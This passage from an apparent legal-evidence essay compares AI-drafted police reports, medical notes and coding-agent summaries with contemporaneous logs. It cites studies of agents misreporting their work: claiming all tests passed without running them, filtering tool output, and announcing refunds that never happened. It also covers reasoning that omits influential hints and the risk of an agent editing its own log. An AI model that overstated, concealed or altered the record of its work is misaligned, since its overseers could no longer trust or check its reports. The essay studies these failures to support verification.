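The officer has a duty to be accurate and may lose their job for lying, but the interests of the company selling the report software are less clear. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that some of these vendors also sell the cameras, licence plate readers and weapons that appear in the reports. Vigilant Solutions, a plate-reader company, once recommended in training slides that officers leave its equipment out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions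 later bought Vigilant and now sells an AI report product. Stanley doubts that any vendor is slanting its drafts yet, so his argument is a reason to test for omissions rather than evidence that they occur.

The comparison with the warehouse is weakest on reliance. A police department uses its reports constantly, but a false sentence may never cause it any trouble. If Cole pleads guilty, the file closes and nobody checks the recording. Reports serve prosecutions as well as daily police work, which makes them similar to the accident statement in *Palmer*.

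The neighbour's remark that she saw Cole drive the van away raises the problem from *Johnson v. Lutz*. She has no duty to the police department, so the report may be good evidence that she made the remark, but it doesn't make the remark reliable. An AI narrative can hide the fact that the claim comes from her if it changes "the neighbour said she saw Cole" to "Cole was seen driving the van".

The opponent can still try to show that the method was untrustworthy. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) notes that vendors keep secret the algorithms that organise these drafts, so even the police cannot examine them. If the first draft is gone too, Cole's lawyer has the burden of showing a fault but little evidence to use.

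### Whether supervisors can tell

Departments count on supervisors to catch bad reports. Adams and colleagues tested this with 92 reviewers, all sergeants or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, officers had written 20 of the 80 with Draft One. The reviewers were not told which ones, and they did no better than chance when they tried to guess.

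The reviewers nevertheless rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two kinds of report were equally good (p = 0.038). Adams estimates that using AI moved a report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile for perceived accuracy. The AI-assisted reports also scored lower on the other five dimensions, although there was no reliable difference in overall quality. They were harder to read by objective measures. Yet reviewers approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

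The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence. Even if there were no real differences, six independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one result below the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also point out that all six differences went in the same direction, and six coin flips would all match only 3% of the time. But the ratings aren't independent like coin flips, because a reviewer who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything.

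Rated accuracy can also differ from actual accuracy. A supervisor can judge whether "he reached into his waistband" fits the rest of the report, but needs the footage or a witness to know whether it happened. A fluent false sentence could therefore score higher than a clumsy true one. The ratings do not show that the AI-assisted reports contained more false statements, or how many either group contained.

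The ACLU, which opposes AI-written police reports, concluded that experienced managers recognise the drop in accuracy, but the approval rates suggest that this made little difference. Reviewers also marked the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as expected of a tool that works from a transcript, yet approved them just as often. A supervisor's approval is therefore weak evidence that anyone noticed what was missing.

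Axon's research looks more favourable. According to the study overview on Axon's *Draft One* page, 24 experts rated reports without knowing how officers had written them. Reports written with Draft One scored significantly better on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a similar comparison of 113 pairs of reports, in which the terminology score rose from 3.97 to 4.20. These results are compatible with those of Adams and colleagues, because the five qualities Axon lists do not include accuracy, and a report can use the right terms and still be wrong.

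Officers' own impressions are not much help either. *No Man's Hand* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which Draft One did not make officers write reports any faster, yet about half of the officers who had used it later said it had saved them time. Officers who misjudge how long a report took may also misjudge how carefully they checked it.

### What California and Utah require

Some prosecutors have refused AI-drafted reports. King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced in a 2024 memo published by GeekWire that it would not accept them for now. Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police in November 2026 about disclosing AI use in their narratives.

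Utah and California have passed laws instead. Utah's SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect in May 2025. It requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record written wholly or partly with generative AI, and the author must certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require anyone to keep the AI draft.

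California's governor approved SB 524 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Under the resulting *Penal Code section 13663*, a police report written with AI must name the program, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true and correct. The officer's department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

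Disclosing that AI drafted a report warns the reader and also makes the report easier to find later. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, puts a notice on its AI-drafted reports, and when EFF asked for them, the office found more than 3,000 with a keyword search. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list theirs. If someone discovers that the software mishears a local street name, only the sheriff's office can easily find the reports to recheck.

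California's law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This fits the hearsay definition, since the officer hasn't asserted anything until they adopt the text. The rule also makes it harder to accuse an officer of changing their story merely because the signed report differs from the draft. But Cole's lawyer could still use the draft to ask why the officer removed a sentence, or kept one that the recording does not support.

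Both laws have gaps. California's definition covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. It may not cover an ordinary chatbot that a detective types notes into, although Utah's law would. California also doesn't expressly require departments to keep what an officer typed into the drafting software, so the records they must keep may not show whether the officer or the software wrote "seemed nervous".

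In 2026, Utah legislators considered another bill, which would have required departments to publish some information about their AI use. The Senate passed it 28 to 0, but the House returned it without passing it, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

### AI-written medical notes

Doctors use similar software, often called an AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the note. Medical notes fit the business records exception better than police reports do, because the doctor was in the room and has a professional duty to be accurate, and the note's main purpose is treatment. The next doctor will act on the note, so an error has a fair chance of being noticed, though possibly only after it has harmed the patient.

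There is also more reason to trust the patient's own words than a bystander's. Rule 803(4) admits statements made for medical diagnosis or treatment, because a patient who lies about their symptoms risks the wrong treatment. But the exception covers what the patient said, so it is no reason to trust a symptom that the software added.

Asgari and colleagues measured such additions in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes against transcripts of the consultations. In 1.47% of the sentences, they found something the transcript did not support. They classed 44% of those errors as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the content the clinicians looked for, but a smaller share of the omissions were major.

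The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so an error rate of 1.47% works out at roughly two unsupported sentences and one major error for every five notes. The rate varied with the instructions the researchers gave the model, so a hospital can't assume that a different product, or the same product after an update, will perform similarly. Because the researchers worked from transcripts, their figures don't include errors that speech recognition makes before the model starts writing.

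A doctor who reads the note the same day can catch many of these errors, but thorough checking takes time. The ACLU's article quotes Adams citing a 2026 study in which AI scribes saved doctors about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. If a doctor saw 20 patients in that time, an extra 40 seconds of checking per note would use up the saving. Hospitals that buy the software to save time therefore have a reason not to look closely at how much checking doctors do.

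A lawyer or insurer reading a note should also consider what they want to use it for. The doctor probably checked the dose of a drug, because a mistake could hurt the patient. The doctor had less reason to check a passing remark about how an accident happened, which may matter little for treatment but a great deal in a lawsuit.

### What happened when courts presumed that Horizon was right

The British Post Office prosecutions show the harm that can result when an organisation trusts a routine record completely. From 1999, the Post Office used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, to record transactions in its branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible. Over about 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison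 in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000.

Horizon's records had much of what Rule 803(6) requires. The system made them automatically, at the time of each transaction, and a large organisation relied on them every day. But in December 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

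The Post Office's reliance on Horizon did not expose the system's errors, because the Post Office did not bear their cost. In the warehouse, a wrong count hurts the company that made it, but when Horizon showed a false shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the branch manager, and many paid. Because it could recover shortfalls this way, the Post Office had good reason not to look for bugs.

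English law made the problem worse. Until 2000, a party offering a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as unworkable. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. This works for a speedometer or a traffic light. But branch managers could see only that the figures were wrong, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known bugs. To challenge the presumption, the accused needed evidence of a fault, which they could not find without access to the system.

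In its 2021 judgment, the Court of Appeal said that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a real loss that the accused had to explain. In a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked whether to change the presumption. It suggested treating complex software differently from ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs.

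American law has no identical presumption for business records, but Rule 803(6) can leave an opponent in a similar position. Once the proponent shows that a record was routine, the opponent has to show that it is untrustworthy. This is fair if both sides can examine how the organisation made the record. If a department has discarded the AI's draft and the vendor won't explain its software, a judge could reasonably treat the missing information as a reason to distrust the record.

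### When an AI-written record deserves trust

A routine record written by AI deserves something like the trust that courts give a clerk's count if it meets these conditions:

- Someone who saw or heard the event checked the record while they still remembered it, and compared the important sentences with the recording.
- The organisation needs the record for its own work, and would suffer if it were wrong.
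- The record shows which claims came from outsiders, such as a bystander or a patient, so that readers can judge those separately.
- The organisation has measured how often its records are wrong by comparing a sample with the original recordings, and repeats this after software updates.
- A person whom the record could harm can get the first draft and the recording, along with whatever else they need to trace an error.

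A record that fails one of these conditions may still be useful. A doctor might reasonably rely on an unchecked note to schedule a follow-up appointment, since a mistake would be easy to fix, but the same note would be a poor reason to accuse a patient of fraud.

Trust can also vary within a single record. In the officer's report about the van, the time of the visit to the neighbour is probably right, because the camera recorded it and the officer had no reason to get it wrong. The report is also decent evidence that the neighbour accused Cole, if the officer checked her words against the recording. But to judge whether Cole took the van, someone still has to ask the neighbour what she saw.

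## Preferring logs made at the time to accounts given later

Cole's neighbour texted her sister "Cole is driving the van off right now" as it happened. A detective who interviews the neighbour a month later may get a fuller account, but by then she has had time to forget things and read about the event in the local paper. AI agents leave a similar pair of records. While an agent works, the software running it usually keeps a log, an automatic record of each command and its result. When the agent finishes, it writes a summary for whoever set the task. If the two conflict, the log usually deserves more trust, though not mainly because it was made sooner.

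### What the law infers from timing

Rule 803(1), the exception for present sense impressions, covers what people say during an event or "immediately after" it, when they have had little time to forget or, the drafters thought, to lie. The treatise chapter *§ 33.04 Present Sense Impressions* points out that the rule does not require that whoever heard the statement could check it on the spot, although lawyers once assumed this safeguard, so the neighbour's text can qualify even if her sister read it miles away.

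Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, lets a witness who no longer remembers an event well read out a record made when it was fresh in their mind. "Fresh" allows more delay than "immediately" in Rule 803(1), but the witness has to come to court and vouch for the record. If the neighbour wrote down the van's number plate that evening, she could testify two years later that she had copied it carefully, and Cole's lawyer could ask her about the street lamp. If she had died, the note would not qualify under Rule 803(5), but the court could still admit her text under Rule 803(1).

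An agent's own notes resemble a recorded recollection with no witness to vouch for it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that agents resuming a long task in a new session depend on records of the earlier work. If the new session has only those notes, the agent can't vouch for them any better than a stranger could.

### Posner's objection

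The best-known attack on Rule 803(1) came in a gun case before the federal appeals court in Chicago. According to Justia's *United States v. Boyce* (2014), a woman named Portis called 911 and said that Boyce had a gun. When the operator pressed her, she went from "I think so" to "Yes!" and, after a warning about perjury, to "I'm positive." Police later saw Boyce throw away a handgun. Portis took back her story after Boyce wrote to her from prison asking her to lie for him. Neither side called her as a witness, so the jury heard the recording instead.

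Judge Posner, in *United States v. Darnell Boyce*, agreed that the recording was admissible but thought the exception had no basis in psychology. He wrote that "most lies in fact are spontaneous" and quoted an article's claim that people need less than a second to make one up. Courts had also stretched "immediately" to as long as 23 minutes. He wanted a simpler rule that would admit hearsay if it is reliable, jurors can understand its strengths and limits, and it will make a correct outcome more likely.

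The evidence rules committee put his criticism on its agenda in April 2014 (U.S. Courts, 2014). The Federal Judicial Center's later *Review of Scientific Literature on the Reliability of Present Sense Impressions* (Lau, 2016) found no study that had tested the exception directly. Related research suggests that inventing a coherent lie usually takes more effort than telling the truth, so time pressure may prevent some lies. But people who stand to gain may lie by default and need time to decide to be honest. Paying attention to an event also tends to make perception more accurate. Lau considered the evidence inconclusive, though it gave the drafters' intuition some support.

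Boyce's case suggests a stronger reason to prefer early statements. Portis could have lied to the operator, but Boyce's later letters could not have influenced her call. A recording protects a statement from later events, and a computer's log does the same.

### Why speed proves little for a model

The argument that a prompt statement is more believable because lying takes effort fails for a language model. A model produces text one piece at a time, so a false sentence takes no longer than a true one of the same length. If an agent writes "All tests passed" one second after a test run, the speed is no reason to believe it. Promptness only makes the report more likely to be complete, because the test results are still in the text the model is working from. After hours of work, the software running the agent may have cut or condensed them.

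A log is more trustworthy than a model's later account mainly because the model does not write the log. When an agent makes a tool call, such as running a command or searching a database, other software carries it out and records the result. Similarly, a thermometer in a vaccine store can record the temperature every minute. If an agent later reports that the vaccines stayed cold, anyone can check that claim against readings the agent did not produce.

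A log like this is probably not hearsay under the machine-output cases, such as the one about the Google Earth tack, so it wouldn't need Rule 803(1) to be admissible.

### How agents' reports compare with the record

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software. Yang and colleagues took 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with such agents, and compared each with the record of the work before it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), though most individual claims were sound. The developers had agreed to publish their sessions, so the results may differ for private company work.

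The researchers also studied what kinds of mistakes agents make, using 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the old version. This sample probably contains too large a share of mistakes that users can easily notice.

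Agents' reports may also describe the plan instead of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions from the same collection. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report mentioned about one action in eleven. That isn't alarming in itself, because any summary has to leave out most actions.

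The more troubling result came from comparing the order of actions in the plan, the log and the report. When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to match the log. The further they departed from a plan, the more the report resembled the plan they had abandoned (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect). The measure is coarse because each report contained so few claims. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass," but according to the log it had searched through the test files and never run a test.

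Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, recorded agents working on 37 coding tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened. They then had a language model answer the questions from different records:

| What the reader had | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal, the window where commands and results appear | 73.6% |
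| The full record of the work | 92.7% |

The researchers drew the questions from the full record, so the comparison favors the record. But the reports left out some things a supervisor would want to know. One agent found that, for certain users, changing a password could cause a server error on another device, but its progress reports did not explain this. The gap remained for 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, where readers answered 57% of the questions from the reports and 92% from the full record.

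When the researchers asked the agents themselves the questions during the work, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. Asking an agent a specific question can therefore work well while the record is still in its working text. But a supervisor who has never heard of the password problem won't ask about it.

Agents make similar mistakes in customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated cases handled by eight families of models, and 1,730 of the cases ended in failure. In 45% of the failed airline cases and 47% of the failed retail cases, the agent told the customer it had succeeded, for example by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. Across all cases, including the successful ones, the rate was about 6%. In telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the result, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. The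 customer's ability to check may explain the lower rate, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

A second AI may not catch the error. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on the customer service cases, partly because confident closing messages misled them.

Yang and colleagues got better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when they simply asked whether a report contained any, and 87%, with fewer false alarms, when they had it split the report into claims and compare each one with the record.

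### Whether stated reasons match what influenced the answer

A log can show that the chatbot gave Cole's name, but it usually can't show why. The detective can ask the chatbot for its reasons, but the explanation may leave out what influenced the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 downloadable reasoning models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint had probably influenced it. The model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, ranging from 40% to 90% across models. The rate was 36% when the hint was that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation.

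These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure acknowledgment. A second method of classifying the same cases gave 83% instead of 70%. Young also cites a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's own test, which used more explicit hints, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 75% of the time. An official therefore can't assume that one of these figures applies to a different system.

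A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. The models had to pick one option, so some answers may have been too short to mention the hint, but many readers see only the final answer.

If the detective's prompt mentions that his sergeant suspects Cole, the chatbot may justify its answer with the timeline and Cole's old job without mentioning the sergeant. The detective can run a small version of Young's test by removing the sergeant's opinion from the prompt and asking again several times in new sessions. If Cole's name stops coming up, the opinion probably mattered, whatever reasons the chatbot gave.

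An agent's stated decision can be more reliable than the reasons it gives. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), models playing poker almost always made the move they had announced, but the move often did not follow from their written reasoning. A supervisor might trust such an agent's "I will fold" as a prediction without accepting its explanation for folding.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer has one advantage over an explanation someone requests later, because the request can't have influenced the reasoning. But the model writes both, so neither is as independent of the model as a log is.

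### Šekrst's two conditions

Šekrst applies a stricter standard to a model's statements about itself. Her reference condition requires "I" to refer to the system that produced the statement. Her causation condition requires the reported state to have helped produce the report. She compares a report that fails this condition to a recording of someone saying it is raining, which is no evidence of today's weather.

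She studied two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers had published versions from many stages of training. She ran the same 40 test items at each stage, collected about 90,000 responses, and counted phrases in the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appeared in Pythia's main training text, which contains 383 billion tokens, or word-sized pieces. It appeared about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues that developers used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant.

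The finished assistant's answers depended on the wording of the question. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 attempts. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25.

Early versions failed the reference condition because "I" usually referred to a person or character in the text they were continuing. Šekrst concluded that nobody had shown that the finished assistant met the causation condition, which leaves open whether a model could. The assistant's denials of consciousness are therefore no better evidence than its claims to be conscious.

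Her models were tiny by current standards. She cites a 2025 experiment on larger Claude models in which a researcher inserted a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model reported it. Under favourable conditions, the model reported the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when none had been inserted. Such reports can apparently depend on an internal state, but not reliably.

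Her conditions are easier to apply to "I ran the tests" because there is an outside record. The word "I" is misleading if another agent ran the tests and this one copied the result. The causal condition requires that the agent would have written something else if a test had failed. An office can check this by planting a fault that makes a test fail. If the agent still reports that all tests passed, its usual assurance is very weak evidence that they did.

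### An agent reports that all tests passed

A company asks an agent to fix the program that pays its suppliers. The agent finishes and reports, "All tests passed." The manager opens the log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Test run started, 48 tests found |
| 14:03 | 46 passed, 2 skipped, 0 failed |
| 14:10 | Agent edited the payment file |
| 14:12 | Agent sent its report |

A skipped test is one that the test software found but did not run. The agent's report is wrong because 46 tests passed and the other two produced no result. The agent may have relied on the "0 failed", since test software often treats a run as successful if nothing fails. The manager can act without first deciding whether the agent was careless or deceptive.

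She looks up the two skipped tests and finds that one checks whether the program can pay the same invoice twice. The detailed log lists the reason as "no database connection". That is a common and innocent problem, but she still needs the invoice test's result before Friday's payments. If the log had shown the agent marking them to be skipped, she would have had reason to inspect the rest of its work.

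The 14:10 entry matters even more. The agent changed the payment file after the test run, so the 46 passes apply to an older version of the program. She should connect the database and run all 48 tests again.

### When the log prevails and when to doubt it

The log should outweigh the agent's account of what it did, when it did it and what result came back, as long as separate software wrote the log and the agent could not edit it. The account is still useful for finding the relevant entries and for learning what the agent was trying to do. If the account describes an action that has no matching entry, the action remains unproven. The missing entry doesn't prove that the action never happened unless the software would have recorded it.

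Some entries look like a log but are the agent's own account. In AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks involving email, shopping and payments, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani found that two agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever the result. A reader should therefore check what wrote an entry before trusting it as a log.

An agent can also filter a genuine log. Yang and colleagues describe one that ran a program to check code for errors and kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." But the program can print the "No fixes applied" line even when it finds errors, and a later check found a formatting error in the code. The reader needs the full output, including any warnings.

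A complete and accurate log may still prove less than the agent claims. Another agent in the same study used a stand-in for the real service to test whether a plug-in would start. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

A log made at the time can still be wrong if the software or instrument that produced it is faulty. The Post Office's Horizon system recorded transactions as they happened and still showed shortfalls that did not exist. A faulty thermometer can record a safe temperature every minute while vaccines spoil. The best check is a record that doesn't depend on the same equipment, such as a bank statement or a second thermometer. An agent with permission to change its own log could delete the entries showing that it skipped two tests, so the company using the agent should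 store the log where the agent can't edit it.

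## Deciding what to do when the source cannot be questioned

Suppose Cole's neighbour dies before the trial, and the company behind the detective's chatbot retires the model that named Cole. Nobody can now question either one. Under American hearsay law, the neighbour's death lets the prosecution try a few extra exceptions, but each requires a reason beyond her death for using her words.

### Why a witness's absence is not enough

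Indiana University's *Rule 804. Exceptions* lists five kinds of unavailability under Rule 804(a). The declarant may have a legal privilege not to testify, may refuse despite a court order, or may testify that they don't remember the subject. They may be dead or too ill to come. Or they may be absent, and the party offering their statement has tried and failed to bring them in by subpoena or other reasonable means. A treatise chapter, *§ 34.02 Unavailability*, points out that the testimony is what has to be unavailable, so a person sitting in the courtroom can qualify by claiming a privilege.

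A witness's absence explains why the court can't have better evidence, but it is no reason to believe the evidence that remains. If absence were enough to admit a statement, it would be easier to use the statements of an accuser who had vanished than those of one willing to answer questions. Rule 804(b) therefore admits an absent witness's statement only if it meets further conditions.

The exception for former testimony applies if the neighbour testified at an earlier hearing where Cole had an opportunity and a similar motive to question her. His lawyer need not have used the opportunity well. But if that hearing was only about bail, the lawyer may have had no reason to ask about the street lamp, and a judge could find that the motives differed.

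A statement against interest is one that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it, because it could cost them money or send them to prison. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a courier caught with cocaine admitted transporting it and said it belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker. Naming someone else may win the speaker leniency.

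Forfeiture by wrongdoing has a different basis. Under *Rule 804*(b)(6), which dates from 1997, a party loses its hearsay objection if it wrongfully caused the declarant's absence, or acquiesced in wrongdoing that caused it, and intended that result. *Understanding Evidence* (§ 34.06, "Forfeiture by Wrongdoing") gives killing or scaring a witness as examples. If Cole had frightened the neighbour into leaving the country to stop her testifying, the prosecution could use her words against him even if they were doubtful, and the jury would decide how much weight to give them.

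An AI's admission of error has little in common with a statement against interest, because a chatbot loses nothing by writing "I was wrong about Cole." Models also often abandon correct answers when users challenge them. But a vendor may lose sales by announcing that its own software misidentifies people in dark pictures, so that announcement deserves more trust than a claim that the software works well.

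### The residual exception and corroboration

If no listed exception fits, *Rule 807. Residual Exception* lets a party offer a hearsay statement that has "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness" and is more probative on its point than any other evidence the party can obtain through reasonable efforts. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

To judge trustworthiness, the court considers the circumstances in which the declarant made the statement and any corroborating evidence. Courts disagreed about whether corroboration should count until a 2019 amendment required judges to consider it when it exists, though a statement can in principle qualify without it. The Federal Judicial Center's *Hearsay (801-807)* describes the amendment as fixing several problems that courts had with the rule.

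Suppose the van's owner sues Cole and wants to use the dead neighbour's remark. A traffic camera recorded the van leaving the street at the time she gave. That supports her claim that someone drove it away, but the parties disagree about who was driving, and the footage doesn't show the driver. A petrol receipt with Cole's card number, from a station along the route, would help much more.

Evidence that corroborates an AI-relayed claim can also make the claim unnecessary. The chatbot wrote that Cole "still had a key". If his former employer's register shows that he never returned one, the claim looks far more reliable, but the owner no longer needs it, because the register is better evidence. The residual exception would be more useful where an AI had processed something that no longer exists. If a tool transcribed an interview and a fire then destroyed the recording, the transcript might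 be the best evidence left. The judge could check it against the interviewer's notes and consider the tool's accuracy on similar recordings.

### What makes an AI source unavailable

Rule 804(a) applies to people, but its five grounds have rough counterparts among AI systems.

| Ground for a person | Nearest counterpart for an AI | What may still be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Death or illness | The developer has retired or changed the model | Running the old version, if someone kept a copy |
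| No memory of the subject | Nobody kept the prompt, the attached documents or the settings | Searching the user's device and the vendor's records |
| Refusal to testify | The vendor won't let anyone test the system | A court order, or a contract that requires access |
| Privilege | The vendor claims that the details are trade secrets | Inspection under a confidentiality order |
| Absence despite reasonable efforts | A foreign company runs the system and a subpoena can't reach it | Asking the local customer to run the tests |

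Unlike a dead witness, a retired model may be available to question again, because its files can survive. If anyone could download the model, the detective's department could have kept a copy. A changed model can be more misleading than a retired one, since the product still answers under the same name. Its new answer about Cole shows how the current version handles the notes, and the old version may have handled them differently.

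A missing prompt is often the worst loss. Without a record of the question, nobody can repeat it or find out whether the detective suggested the answer, even with a perfect copy of the model.

A vendor's refusal is a weaker excuse than the other problems, because the vendor could change its mind. The fifth ground in Rule 804(a) requires reasonable efforts to bring in the declarant, and the same requirement makes sense here. A party that never asked for access, or that signed a contract giving up access, shouldn't be able to call the system untestable.

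### When a party has deleted the records

Under the hearsay rules, a party that wrongfully keeps a witness away can't benefit from the absence. *§ 34.02 Unavailability* explains that if this party wants to use the witness's statement, it can't get the statement admitted by calling the witness unavailable. If the other side wants to use the statement, the forfeiture exception removes the wrongdoer's hearsay objection.

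Deleted AI records should be treated similarly. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a damaged roof because its AI system concluded from photographs that the damage was old. If the insurer deleted the photographs and the system's settings, it shouldn't be able to rely on the conclusion as though someone could still check it. Suppose instead that a homeowner has a screenshot in which the insurer's chatbot says the policy covered storm damage. If the insurer deleted the conversation, it is in a poor position to object that the screenshot lacks context.

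The forfeiture exception covers only a party that meant to make the witness unavailable, which makes it hard to apply when records are deleted routinely. Many companies delete chat records automatically after a fixed period, and some police software has by default discarded its first drafts. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), on lost electronic information, also distinguishes by intent. It applies when a party should have kept information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't replace it. A judge can then order measures to repair the harm to the other side, but can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

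An official can apply a simpler rule to the insurer. Because the insurer chose the deletion period and wants to use the conclusion, it should bear the consequences if nobody can test that conclusion. Routine deletion is still weak evidence that the insurer had something to hide, and it doesn't prove the damage was recent.

### Running the same version again

If the model and the prompt are both still available, someone can run the model again. This is the closest thing to questioning it, but repeated answers are easy to misread.

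Suppose the detective enters the same notes in 50 new sessions, and the chatbot names Cole in 47 of them. He has learned that this model, given these notes, names Cole about 94% of the time, not that there is a 94% chance that Cole took the van. If the notes leave out another former employee who had a key, all 50 answers have the same gap.

Evidence supports a claim when it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Once the notes and the model are fixed, a 51st run is as likely to name Cole if he is innocent as if he is guilty. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the extra run does not change the odds of his guilt. Accounts from fifty neighbours who had each looked out of a different window could change the odds, because each account would depend separately on what happened.

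Repeating the question can still show that an answer is unstable. If the chatbot names Cole in 20 of 50 runs and one of four other people in the remaining 30, its first answer was largely a matter of chance.

Changing the prompt tells the detective more, because it shows what the answer depends on. He could make one change at a time:

- Remove the neighbour's remark. If Cole's name disappears, the chatbot was mostly relaying her accusation, and its answer adds little to hers.
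- Swap Cole's name with another employee's throughout the notes. If the chatbot still names Cole, it is responding to the name and not to the facts about him.
- Add that Cole was in hospital that night. If the chatbot still names him, it is ignoring evidence that should clear him.
- Reorder the list of former employees. If it always picks the first, the answer is worthless.

Roth compares this kind of testing to asking a human expert hypothetical questions. She also wants parties to disclose their earlier runs. If someone photographs an accident scene from several angles and shows the court only the most helpful picture, the other side should get the other pictures. Similarly, a prosecutor who tried several settings on a DNA program should have to hand over every result. Otherwise a party can keep changing the prompt until it gets the answer it wants. The detective should therefore write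 down his variations in advance and report all the outcomes.

*Human Confrontation* (Coleman, 2026) suggests rerunning a laboratory test only when the defendant is likely to demand a witness. A laboratory could automate the testing of most samples, then repeat a test with an analyst watching if the case was heading for trial. This would save money, but the laboratory would have to preserve enough of each sample to test again. Similarly, a police force that hoped to rerun a chatbot would have to keep the notes, the settings and access to the old version.

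### Relying on earlier tests

Even if nobody can run the system again, someone may already have tested it. The hearsay exception for former testimony is a useful guide for judging those tests, because it depends on whether someone with the right motive had a fair chance to find faults in the testimony.

A vendor's own tests are a weak substitute, since the vendor wants to sell the product. Roth describes criticism from Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist, who noted that no financially independent body had tested STRmix, one of the two main programs for interpreting mixed DNA samples in the United States. Independent researchers can't always run their own tests. In a 2025 interview for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's podcast, Roth said that Berkeley had sought licences to study STRmix and TrueAllele, the other main program. TrueAllele's vendor refused outright, she said, and STRmix's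 vendor set impossible conditions.

Outside experts can find many errors when they can examine a machine's code. One who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine, documented 19,500 errors and believed that nine of them could affect the alcohol reading. The court still admitted the reading, partly because he couldn't say with reasonable certainty that the errors had made it false in that case. It also ordered changes to the program for future use.

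The tests should also resemble the case. A DNA program may do well on a fresh sample from two strangers and badly on a tiny, degraded one from several relatives. Roth found that laboratories often give such programs samples too difficult for human analysts, so an average accuracy rate can mislead.

Some outputs are hard to test. DNA programs report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample divided by their probability if he didn't. Researchers can mix samples from known people and count how often the program wrongly includes someone. But no one knows the "true" ratio for a messy crime scene sample, so these tests may not reveal that the program reported 10,000 when only 1,000 was justified. A chatbot's claim to be "90% sure" about Cole is similarly hard to test, though researchers could check how often its 90% claims are right across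 many solved cases.

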